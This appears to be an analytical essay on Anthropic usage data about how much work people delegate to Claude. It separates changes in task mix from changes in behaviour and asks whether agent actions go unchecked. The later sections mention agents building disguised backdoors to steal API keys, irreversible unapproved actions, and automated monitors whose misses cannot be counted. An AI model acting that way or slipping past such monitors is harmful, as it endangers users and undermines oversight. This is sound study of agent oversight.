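Suppose that people use Claude only for coding and learning, and that 60% of coding conversations and 20% of learning conversations are automated. If the two uses are equally common, the overall automation share is 40%. If coding then grows to 70% of conversations, the share rises to 48%, although people delegate coding and learning at the same rates as before.

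The general formula divides a change in the share into a behaviour part and a mix part, each summed over the groups:

change in share = Σ (average weight × change in group rate) + Σ (average group rate × change in weight)

A group's weight is its fraction of all conversations, and its rate is the automation share within it. "Average" means the midpoint between the earlier and later values. In the example, no group's rate changed, so the behaviour part is zero. The mix part is 60 × 0.2 for coding minus 20 × 0.2 for learning, which accounts for all 8 points. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates between countries with different age structures.

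Averaging the old and new values matters when rates and weights change together. If coding also becomes 65% automated, the total rises 11.5 points to 51.5%. The behaviour part is coding's average weight times the rise in its automation rate, 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, and the mix part is 8.5 points. Using the old weights and old rates would instead give 2.5 points for behaviour and 8 for mix, leaving 1 point that belongs to neither.

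Changes in the mix of uses and changes in behaviour can also move the total automation rate in opposite directions. Suppose the rate rises by 4 points in both uses, to 64% for coding and 24% for learning, while coding shrinks from half of all conversations to 30%. The total falls from 40% to 36% even though coders and learners are both delegating more, so someone who watches only the total would wrongly conclude that people are delegating less.

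The mix part is misleading as evidence about people's habits, but it still matters for agentic risk. If coding grows, people hand over more work, and the harm from unchecked work can grow with it. A large behaviour part is a reason to ask whether people have stopped checking the AI's work, while a large mix part is a reason to examine the added work.

Anthropic published a split of this kind for the autonomy gap between Claude Code and chat or Cowork, and about two-thirds of that gap came from behaviour. The main reports give totals and some figures by occupation for the automation share over time, so readers can only estimate the two parts.

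### Which work people delegate most

The largest differences between tasks depend on how much of the answer the request already determines. In the March 2025 edition, Anthropic found the most task iteration in the work of copywriters and editors, while the work of translators and interpreters was among the most directive. Both produce text, but the source document settles most of what a translation should say, whereas an editor has to judge whether a draft is good. Even so, people don't always delegate translation, since nearly all the validation conversations in the first sample were people checking translations.

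For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic compared the wording of the tasks that ranked highest for each interaction type, using only tasks with at least 1,000 conversations. "Create", "develop" and "draft" were prominent among the directive tasks, "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" among those with the most task iteration, and "explain" among the learning tasks. People seem more likely to hand over a whole job when they start from nothing than when they already have a text. A shift from revising to creating would therefore raise the directive share.

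Task difficulty matters much less. Anthropic found that a task's automation share was essentially unrelated to the years of schooling needed to understand the prompts, on both Claude.ai and the API. A rise in the share is therefore not evidence that people have started delegating harder work.

### The 2025 rise and the mix of tasks

Appel and colleagues concluded that changes in the mix of tasks did not drive the 12-point rise in the directive share by August 2025, because the share rose across many occupational categories. Changes in the sizes of those categories also support this conclusion.

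| Occupational category | December 2024 | August 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 37% | 36% | −1 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 10% | 8% | −2 |
| Educational instruction and library | 9% | 12% | +3 |
| Life, physical and social science | 6% | 7% | +1 |
| Business and financial operations | 6% | 3% | −3 |
| Management | 5% | 3% | −2 |

The four categories that shrank lost about 8 points in total, which went to other categories in the table or to ones too small to appear in it. Even if every conversation that disappeared had been collaborative and every one that replaced it had been directive, the directive share would have risen by 8 points, not 12. A realistic figure is much smaller. In March 2025, the automation shares of computing tasks and of community and social service tasks differed by roughly 25 points. If the growing categories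 were that much more directive than the shrinking ones, the change in mix would account for about 2 points of the rise.

The mix of tasks within an occupational category can also change. New-code tasks gained 4.5 points of all conversations over the period, while debugging lost about 3. Both belong mostly to computing, so a comparison of whole categories would count this shift as a change in behaviour. If 60% of new-code conversations were directive, compared with 20% of debugging conversations and 30% of conversations about the other tasks that lost share, the shift would have added about 1.6 points to the directive share.

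Product features also brought in new work. Web search arrived in March 2025, and the share of conversations about searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%. Internet-based research rose from 0.003% to 0.27% after Research mode launched in April, and the development of instructional materials rose from 0.2% to 1.5%. Together these gains are only 2 points of all conversations, so they can't have moved the total far. A breakdown by individual task would probably attribute a few of the 12 points to changes in the task mix, and most of Appel and colleagues' conclusion would still hold.

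Their check is weaker against a change in users. If newcomers delegate more than established users whatever the task, their arrival raises the directive share in every occupation at once. In this hypothetical case, new users grow from 20% to 50% of the total, in coding and in writing alike:

| Directive share | Established users | New users | All users, 20% new | All users, 50% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
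| Coding | 20% | 50% | 26% | 35% |
| Writing | 30% | 60% | 36% | 45% |

The directive share rises by 9 points in both occupations, although nobody has changed how they work. An analyst who found the same rise in coding and writing might well interpret it as a change in behaviour. Appel and colleagues note that changes in the user base could also explain the increase in delegation, and they describe Claude's consumer base as having broadened over those eight months.

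Later data give a rough limit on how much new users could have raised the directive share. In February 2026, the directive share was about 9 percentage points higher among people who had joined in the previous six months than among longer-standing users. If the gap was the same in 2025, raising the proportion of newcomers by 30 points would have added less than 3 points to the directive share, and replacing every old user with a new one would have added only about 9. New users probably caused some of the rise but not all of it. The limit is loose because this comparison divides users only by time since sign-up, and the gap between casual and professional users, for instance, might be wider.

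Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the directive share by sign-up date and task. It has the data, since it compared new and established users within the same narrowly defined tasks when studying their success rates.

### Mix effects in later samples

Changes in occupational mix don't explain the reversal of November 2025. Education grew from 12% to 15% of conversations and arts and media from 8% to about 11%, a combined gain of about 6 percentage points. If those two categories were 25 points less automated than the work they displaced, their growth would have lowered the automation share by 1.5 points, but the published fall was 4 points.

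A shift in what people use AI for could explain the smaller changes up to February 2026. Coursework fell by 7 points as a share of all conversations and personal use rose by 7, while the automation share fell by only about 1 point. The shift would account for that whole fall if coursework was about 14 points more automated than personal use. Neither edition gives the automation share for each use in its main text, but a gap of that size is plausible, since automation shares differ by more than that between occupational categories.

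The type of personal use can also affect the augmentation share. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic reported more simple factual questions, such as those about the weather or sports results. These count as learning, so they may explain some of that month's slight rise in augmentation, even though asking them involves no more collaboration than asking for a translation.

Anthropic also reported that users gave Claude slightly more autonomy in February than in November. Augmentation rose too, although one would expect autonomy to fall if augmentation meant closer human control. The average value of tasks on Claude.ai, measured by the hourly wage of US workers who do them, fell from $49.30 to $47.90 over the same period, because simple questions became more common and coding moved to the API. One would expect most of these changes from a broader and more casual group of users.

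### Why automation differs between countries

The mix of countries can change as well, and people in different countries delegate to different degrees. To compare countries of different sizes, Appel and colleagues introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

AUI = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the working-age population

The Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64). A value of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. In August 2025, Israel had the highest AUI, at 7, followed by Singapore at 4.57. The AUI was 3.62 in the United States, 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. Income accounts for much of the difference between countries. Those with 1% higher GDP per working-age person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person.

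The raw automation shares of these countries aren't comparable because their users do different work. Coding made up more than half of use in India, for example, compared with about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues therefore adjusted for task mix in four steps:

1. For each country, they multiplied each O*NET task's share of use by the automation share of that task worldwide. The sum is the automation share one would expect if people in that country delegated each task as often as people elsewhere.
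2. They regressed the countries' actual automation shares on the expected ones and kept the residuals, which are the differences between the actual shares and those that the regression line predicts.
3. They regressed the AUI on the expected automation shares in the same way and kept those residuals too.
4. They regressed the automation residuals on the AUI residuals.

If coding were 60% of a country's use and writing 40%, and these tasks were 55% and 40% automated worldwide, the country's expected automation share would be 49%. If the regression line also predicted 49% and the actual share was 56%, the country's residual would be 7 points. In the last step, countries that use Claude more than their task mix would predict turn out to automate less than it would predict. The slope is −3.112, so among countries with the same task mix, each additional unit of AUI is associated with an automation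 share about 3 points lower. For a gap in AUI as wide as the one between India and Singapore, the difference is 13 points.

In the regression, differences in use per person account for about 39% of the variation in automation that task mix leaves unexplained (R² = 0.394). Some of the remaining 61% is noise. Appel and colleagues included countries with as few as 200 conversations, where the margin of error on an automation share is about ±7 percentage points.

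Small samples also make the adjustment less reliable, because the privacy minimum of 15 conversations applies to each combination of country and task. The most common task on Claude.ai made up 6% of conversations in November 2025, and 6% of 200 is only 12, so a country with 200 conversations might have almost no visible tasks. Appel and colleagues don't say in their published description of the method how they treated the hidden combinations. If they left these out, the adjustment for small countries is based on only a few tasks, and some of the gap attributed to delegation could still come from task mix.

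Appel and colleagues call the result somewhat counter-intuitive and offer two tentative explanations. One is that cultural and economic factors affect how people delegate. The other is that early adopters in every country tend to automate more, so countries with few users have a high automation share. The later finding that longer-standing users are less directive fits poorly with the second explanation, although early adopters in countries with heavy use may differ from those elsewhere.

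Differences in purpose are another possible explanation, and adjusting for O*NET tasks would not remove them. In January 2026, Anthropic found that coursework was most common in the countries with the lowest GDP per person, and personal use was most common in rich ones. A student who has Claude solve a problem set and a curious adult who asks it to explain the same problem could match the same O*NET task, although only the student is delegating. Anthropic notes that coursework may also suit free accounts better than complex professional work does, so people's ability to pay could affect what they use Claude for. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic cited the International Monetary Fund's view that workers in lower-income countries may lack the skills and infrastructure that let AI complement their work. In that edition's survey, people in high-income countries estimated the share of their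 tasks that AI could do today at about 10 percentage points less than people elsewhere did.

### What one country will do as its use grows

This regression compares countries in a single week, so it can't show whether automation will fall as people in a country gain experience with AI. Suppose one country has an AUI of 1 and an automation share of 52%, and another has an AUI of 4 and a share of 43%. Both shares could be 5 points higher a year later, and the gap between them would be the same. Lasting differences between the countries, such as their languages, school systems and kinds of work, can produce the slope even if automation doesn't fall in any country as its people gain experience.

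The regression also can't forecast how growing use would change the worldwide automation share, because the AUI measures each country's use relative to other countries'. The average AUI, weighted by working-age population, is always 1. If every country doubled its use, no AUI would change, and the regression would predict no change in automation anywhere.

Following individual countries over time would be a better test. *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, reports that Australia had the highest AUI of 121 countries in the June 2026 data, at 6.40. Its AUI had been 4.10 in August 2025. If countries move along the regression line as their use grows, Australia's automation share should have fallen by about 7 points over that period, leaving aside changes in its mix of tasks. Anthropic could check this by comparing the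 two dates with the same classifier and products.

The 2026 reports repeat the pattern only in part. In January, Anthropic again found that countries with more use per person automated less, and that they also left fewer decisions to Claude. The report gives no slope to compare with −3.112 and doesn't mention adjusting this result for task mix. Across US states, the relationship was not statistically significant. Anthropic suggests this may be because states differ less in income and use than countries do. There are also only 50 states. Anthropic removed Wyoming from the state analyses and the Seychelles from the country analyses because a large fraction of their traffic was abusive.

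The March 2026 edition covers how unequal use is across countries, not how automated it is, and the June edition cites the earlier finding without retesting it. The result therefore rests on two samples taken three months apart, only one of which has a published adjustment. They provide reasonable evidence of a difference between countries in late 2025, but very little about any trend.

The mix of countries probably matters little for the worldwide automation share. No breakdown by country existed before August 2025, so the earlier rise can't be decomposed directly. Judging by the slope, though, raising the share by 6 points would have required more than half of all conversations to move from countries like the United States to countries like India. The mix later moved slightly the other way, as use per person was stable across countries between August and November 2025 and slightly more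 concentrated in the leading countries by February 2026.

### Women and men

A change in who uses AI could move the automation share by about as much as the changes analysts try to interpret. In the June 2026 survey, women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's, a gap that Anthropic put at 0.33 standard deviations. If women made up 12% of all users, as they did of the linked survey respondents, and grew to 30%, the automation share would fall by about 1.3 points with no change in anybody's habits. That is slightly more than it fell between November 2025 and February 2026.

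The 7.3-point gap in automation between women and men comes partly from which products they use. Claude Code's share of sessions was 6.3 points lower for women than for men, and Anthropic's comparison controls for occupation but not for product. If the automation share were 50 points higher in Claude Code sessions than in chats, this difference would account for about 3 of the 7.3 points. The remainder would still suggest that women delegate less within the same product.

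The figures imply a standard deviation of about 22 points between individuals, three times the gender gap, although part of that spread is noise because Anthropic sampled at most 20 sessions per person. Gender is therefore a weak predictor of how much a person delegates. The data also do not establish that women check Claude's answers more carefully. Women spend more active time in chats and refine results more often, but someone can ask for several new versions of a text without checking any facts in it.

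### Holding the mix fixed

Analysts can remove changes in mix by direct standardisation. They choose one set of weights, such as the task mix of August 2025, and apply it to the group rates of every period:

standardised share = Σ (fixed weight × group's automation rate in that period)

In the coding and learning example, weighting each use at 50% gives a standardised share of 40% both before and after coding grows, so the 8-point rise disappears. If coding also became 65% automated, the standardised share would be 42.5% and the raw share 51.5%.

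When automation rises in some groups and falls in others, the choice of weights can determine whether the standardised share rises or falls. Suppose automation rises by 10 percentage points in coding and falls by 10 in learning. With 70% of the weight on coding and the rest on learning, the standardised share rises by 4 points. With 30% on coding, it falls by 4. Both results are correct, but for different populations. An analyst should publish results for more than one set of weights, or at least choose the weights before seeing the results.

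Weights taken from Claude's own traffic also reflect Claude's users, who do far more coding than the workforce does. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) models how exposed jobs are to AI instead of measuring use, and some of its country summaries change meaningfully when weighted by actual employment, because the exposed occupations employ a different share of workers in each country. An automation share weighted by employment would be more informative about the labour market, but Claude's own task mix is the better starting point for agentic risk, since harm comes from the tasks people actually hand over.

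Outside researchers could standardise the series by task, because Anthropic publishes interaction patterns for individual O*NET tasks. The hidden combinations are less of a problem here than in the country comparison. In August 2025, the most used 20% of tasks accounted for about 87% of Claude.ai conversations, and most of those tasks have enough conversations that the privacy minimums hide little.

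Standardisation holds only the group weights constant. If Anthropic switches to a labelling model that classifies more usage as automation in every group, each group's rate rises, and so does the standardised share. Standardisation also needs a rate for each group in both periods, so work with no earlier equivalent, such as a long Cowork session that edits a folder of files, has to be left out or matched to similar work.

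The work recorded under a single task label can change over time. O*NET's task for correcting errors in software, for example, covers both fixing a missing comma and overhauling a large program. Anthropic points out that users may respond to better models by bringing harder versions of similar tasks. If people keep delegating the easy errors but work through the difficult ones with Claude, the task's automation rate falls, even though no one delegates less of the old work. Standardising by task does not remove this effect, so the fall can look like a change in how people handle the same work.

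The more serious drawback for risk analysis is that standardisation can hide important changes in the mix of uses. If the November 2025 mix were held fixed, for example, the result would not reflect the growth of automated trading on the API, because trading would keep its November weight. A standardised share is useful for finding out whether people have changed their habits, but an analyst looking for risks also needs the raw mix.

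Following the same accounts over time would help with movement between products and remove some differences between users that no published category captures. Newcomers could not affect the result, since they have no earlier conversations. But the comparison would leave out everyone who stopped using Claude in between, possibly including people who handed over too much, got bad results and gave up.

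## Whether delegated work is unattended and consequential

Even if people hand over more of the same work than they did a year earlier, agents become more dangerous as a result only if some of that work includes unattended consequential action, such as a payment that nobody approved. The automation label shows only that a user handed over a task, which could be something harmless like writing a limerick.

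### Four properties behind one label

People who read automation as a warning sign tend to assume that four things are true of an automated task:

- The user handed the task over instead of working on it with the model.
- The model chose how to do it.
- Nobody checked the result before it took effect.
- The effect mattered.

Any of these can be true without the others, as a few invented cases show.

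| Case | Handed over | Model chose how | Nobody checked first | Effect mattered | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude translates a menu for a curious reader | Yes | Barely | Yes | No | Automation |
| An agent with access to a company's email answers customers overnight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Automation |
| A coding agent repairs a live website, and the programmer reads and approves every command | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Automation |
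| A user discusses a pension transfer with Claude over twenty messages, then makes a bad one | No | Partly | No, the user decided | Yes | Augmentation |
| A shop owner discusses pricing with Claude for an hour, and Claude then changes 300 prices in the shop's system | Only at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Augmentation |

Only the email agent and the price changes are both unattended and consequential, and of the two, only the email agent is labeled automation. The menu and the website repair are false positives, because a wrong menu does no harm and the programmer could have stopped any command during the repair. The price changes were unattended because the owner agreed to a plan but never saw the list of 300 changes. They are a false negative because each conversation is labeled by its most frequent pattern, and an hour of discussion outweighed the one instruction that set off the changes.

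The pension transfer may be the most expensive mistake in the table, and it counts as augmentation. But the user made the transfer, so it falls outside agentic risk, which concerns what AI systems do. Someone measuring all the harm that follows from AI advice would have to count it as another miss.

A model can cause harm without having any discretion. If a hospital's software sent translated medicine leaflets straight to the printer, a wrong dose could reach a patient even though the source text had determined almost every choice in the translation. Discretion still adds to the risk, because the system can then do something the user never intended. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* says that because agents act with less human oversight, they have more room to misread what users want and to take actions with unintended consequences.

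If unattended consequential actions are rare, using automation to flag them will produce far more false positives than true positives. Suppose 450 of 1,000 conversations are automated and 10 of the 1,000 contain such an action. Even if all 10 are among the automated ones, 440 of the 450, or 98%, are false positives. The automation share could then rise by several percentage points without any increase in these actions.

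### Ratings of Claude's discretion

Anthropic introduced its 1-to-5 autonomy rating, which is separate from the automation label, in the January 2026 edition of the Index. It rates how much users leave to Claude's judgement, the second of the four properties.

The API has a higher directive share than Claude.ai, but Claude rated API tasks lower for autonomy at every level of complexity, as judged by the schooling needed to understand the prompt. For example, a business that has Claude sort emails into fixed categories hands over the whole job but leaves Claude very little to decide. On Claude.ai, users gave Claude slightly more autonomy on complex tasks than on simple ones.

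Autonomy doesn't rise with the stakes either. Software development and everyday personal tasks both had average autonomy scores of about 3.5, close to the overall average. Someone who lets Claude design a birthday invitation from scratch gives it more decisions to make than someone who tells it to delete a named database.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic rated autonomy on a scale from "none" to "extreme". Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork overall, and higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, with a gap of 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets. Part of the lead may come from the choice of model, since Opus, the most capable model line in the comparison, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of the others.

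An average gap of 0.37 could come from very different patterns. The average would rise by 0.37 if 37 of every 100 sessions moved up one level, and by almost as much if nine sessions moved from "none" to "extreme" and the rest did not change. The second pattern would worry a safety researcher more, but researchers need the full distribution to distinguish it from the first.

The rating leaves out whether anyone reviewed the work before it was used. For example, someone who produced a blog post in Claude Code with a single prompt, and gave no further instructions in the session, may still have read the post twice before publishing it, or a script may have published it unread.

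Users don't necessarily do less work when the model does more. Anthropic compared work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations with those matched to the lowest-paid third. In the best-paid group, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

The June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions gives the most detailed measure of discretion so far. Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in a session, sort them into planning (what to do, and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run), and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning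 decisions.

By this measure, the typical coding session is heavily delegated but still follows a human plan. But many of the mistakes that matter happen in execution. For example, a person may decide to delete old customer records, and the AI may carry out that plan with a command that also deletes current ones.

### How long agents run and who stops them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) comes closest to measuring the other two properties, checks and effects. It uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and from the public API, where Anthropic can see many more kinds of agent but only one tool call at a time.

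Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. At about four turns per session, roughly one session in 250 would contain a turn that long.

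The increase was smooth across model releases. A jump with each new model would have pointed to capability as the cause, so Anthropic suggests that experienced users were building trust, attempting more ambitious work or benefiting from product improvements. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to the doubling of Claude Code's user base between January and mid-February, and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. A measure of the longest turns is evidently as sensitive to changes in the mix of users as the automation share is.

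Anthropic also concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this estimate isn't directly comparable with Claude Code's turn length, since METR measures the difficulty of a task in human working time and turn length is the time Claude runs. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and a system that fails half the time can't safely do consequential work unattended.

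How long an agent runs is a weak indicator of how consequential its work is. One agent can spend 45 minutes running tests on a copy of a program, while another can send a confidential file to the wrong person in a second.

Approval settings are more direct evidence of whether users check the work. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Part of the rise may only be because people learned about the setting.

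Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise Claude, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

That reading is plausible for software, where a programmer can run the result and undo a bad edit. But interruptions replace only a small part of the lost approvals. If they were independent from turn to turn, a four-turn session would have a 31% chance of at least one interruption from an experienced user and a 19% chance from a new one, so most auto-approved sessions would run without intervention. Users supplied missing context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing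 too much. Anthropic says experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

An approval comes before an action, but an interruption usually comes after several. A programmer who stops Claude halfway through a bad edit can restore the old file, but a user who stops it halfway through a mailing list can't recall the messages already sent. Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the focus should be on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. This standard is sensible for reversible work, but when an action can't be undone, the chance to intervene helps only if it comes before the action.

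Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and in 11% of cases it sought approval or confirmation before acting. These pauses put a person back in control, though Anthropic notes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

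Inside Anthropic, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions can accompany better results. These figures cover only Anthropic's staff, who know the tool unusually well.

### What agents do with their tools

Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. Claude judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73%, a human appeared to be in the loop in some way, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

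The 73% is an upper bound on visible human involvement, so at least 27% of tool calls had no human visibly involved. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a message that a moderation system is screening contains human writing, but its author isn't steering the agent. The 73% could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review the output later, where Anthropic can't see it. A human can also be "in the loop in some way" without approving the action before it takes effect.

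Claude found human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

Claude also scored each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. In some clusters at the extremes, the two scores differed widely.

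| Cluster of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Build backdoors to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Move containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieve and display patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploy fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Run routine checks on system health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

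An agent that moves reactive chemicals under close instructions could hurt somebody, while one that checks system health almost alone could do little damage. A measure of delegation would rank the health checks first, even though the chemical work needs more attention. Few clusters scored high on both autonomy and risk, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests.

Claude's risk scores are rough. It rated cryptocurrency trading 2.2, below the 3.6 it gave to responding to fire emergencies and providing fire safety information, although traders can lose real money within minutes. Perhaps the sums were small, or Claude judged the trades to be simulated. Anthropic can't determine whether the trades went through, and it treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as absolute measurements.

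The measured irreversible share, 0.8%, is so small that even a low false-alarm rate could distort it. If Claude caught every irreversible action but also flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones, the true share would be about 0.3%. The same false-alarm rate would barely change a 45% automation share. If Claude instead made no false alarms but missed half the irreversible actions, the true share would be 1.6%.

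It also matters whether calls or jobs are counted, because long agent runs dominate a sample of tool calls just as they dominate the API records. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. Suppose 1,000 calls come from 25 jobs of 40 calls each, and eight of the calls are irreversible. Those eight could belong to anywhere from one to eight jobs, so 4% to 32% of the jobs would include an irreversible action. The "less than one in a hundred" figure for calls may therefore not hold for jobs.

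Anthropic lists other limits. The study covers a single provider, and its Claude Code results may not carry over to law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. The data end in early 2026, and privacy minimums hide any dangerous use that only a handful of companies have adopted.

### The growth of tools that can act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracks the fourth property from outside any AI company, through the tools that developers publish for agents. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public repositories of Model Context Protocol servers, small programs that connect agents to outside systems through a common standard. The paper sorts the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which make changes such as editing a file, sending an email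 or transferring money.

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, while the automation share on Claude.ai rose by only about 3 points over almost the same period. The two populations differ, so the comparison can't show that any group of users took on more risk. It does show that use of action tools can grow quickly while people in chats delegate tasks at nearly the same rate as before.

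The rise came mostly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. An agent can use the same tool to look up a train time or close a bank account, so the tool's type alone no longer shows what the agent did. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for potentially high-stakes financial transactions were growing fast.

Stein measured stakes with O*NET's 0-to-100 rating of how much the decisions in an occupation matter, counting anything above 75 as high. The rating describes the occupation that a tool supports, so it is only a proxy for the stakes of a particular action. Stein measured use by download counts for 3,854 servers and couldn't see whether anyone ran the tools afterwards. The data also exclude companies' private tools.

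An agent's tools determine what it can change, and its settings determine whether a person must approve the change first. An email tool, for example, can be set to wait for approval or to send immediately. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement. Its five levels correspond to roles for the user, from operating the agent to observing it. A count of action tools therefore can't indicate whether use is unattended unless the approval settings are also recorded.

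### Later evidence on checking

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code also found that the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring programs and running pipelines, grew from 14% in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026. Over the same period, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. This shift probably raised the stakes of delegated work, because a mistake in a deployment can affect other people at once.

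*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, which they seem unlikely to do. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck and report that employees have turned to building tools to monitor agents.

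Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an article on the same study, reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This doesn't necessarily mean that people supervise them closely, because an agent that has finished a job and is waiting for the next instruction is also waiting for input, and the person who gives that instruction may never have read the previous result. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

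Software, rather than people, does much of the checking. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor examines every action of the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

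Under the definition used here, an action that only a monitor has examined is still unattended. It is presumably safer than one that nothing has examined, but how much safer depends on how many harmful actions the monitor misses, which can't be determined from the number it blocks.

The same disclosure includes a better scale for delegation than the automation label, because it separates supervised from unsupervised delegation, which the directive label merges. The scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and none at AL5. People supervising a project can still miss most individual actions, judging by the 50 transcripts a week.

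### How much of the directive share could qualify

The published figures allow a rough estimate for the API. In November 2025, 640 of every 1,000 API records were directive. If irreversible actions were as common among them as among the tool calls in the February study, about five of the 640 would contain one. If 27% of those had no human involved, one or two records, about 0.2% of directive use, would contain an unattended irreversible action.

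The 27% may not apply evenly. Companies may require approval for exactly the actions they can't undo, which would bring the estimate close to zero. If irreversible actions instead happen mostly in pipelines that nobody watches, all five would qualify, which is 0.8% of directive use. Many directive API records involve no tool, which would also lower the estimate.

Irreversibility is also a poor measure of consequence. A meeting reminder can't be unsent but hardly matters, while a bad update to a hospital's booking system can be reversed but still disrupt a day of appointments. A broader definition gives a much larger share. If every Claude Code session spent operating software counted as consequential, and users let 20% to 40% of those sessions run without approval, then about 4% to 8% of all sessions would be both unattended and consequential. This is probably too high for sessions spent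 operating software, since many only read a log or restart a test server, and some users watch closely without approving each step. It also leaves out other kinds of consequential work.

In ordinary chats, the share of delegated work that is unattended and consequential is close to zero by definition, because a chatbot that only returns text leaves any action outside the conversation to the person using it. The 32% directive share on Claude.ai in November 2025 could include unattended, consequential action only where Claude had tools that could change something outside the conversation.

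These estimates rest on mismatched samples, but under all of them the great majority of directive use is not both unattended and consequential. The number of unattended, consequential actions can still be large when there are many agents. Anthropic's internal platform produced about a billion agent decisions in August 2026, and at a rate of one in 1,000, that many decisions would include a million such actions. A safety researcher would learn more from that number and its growth than from the percentage of tasks that people delegate.

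A firm figure would require measuring all four properties for the same jobs. Separate totals aren't enough, because the 27% of calls with no visible human and the 0.8% with an irreversible effect could overlap by anywhere from zero to 0.8% of all calls. Anthropic could already publish a joint table for Claude Code, where it can see whole sessions, tool calls and approval settings. The table would show in how many directive sessions Claude used a tool that changes something outside the user's own files, how many of those sessions ran without approval, and how many of the changes the user could have undone. For the API, Anthropic would need its customers' help to link requests into jobs and to learn about later reviews.

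Ordinary code could first pick out the tool calls that send, pay, delete or publish, so that people or a model need to judge only those. With random sampling, at two cases per 1,000 jobs, a reviewer would have to read 50,000 jobs to find 100 examples. A count of tool calls by type would also stay comparable when Anthropic changes its labelling model, though general-purpose browser tools would need closer inspection.

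Approval records would be the hardest part to interpret. A log can show that a person clicked "approve" on a command, but not whether they had read it and understood it well enough to refuse. That depends on how people come to trust a system that is usually right.

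## Whether rising delegation reflects warranted trust or overreliance

A person who approves an agent's command without reading it may be careless, or may have learned from hundreds of earlier commands that reading them changes nothing. Anthropic's logs look the same in both cases. Decades ago, psychologists who studied pilots, ships' crews and plant operators worked out how to tell these cases apart, and most of their terms also apply to AI agents.

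### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

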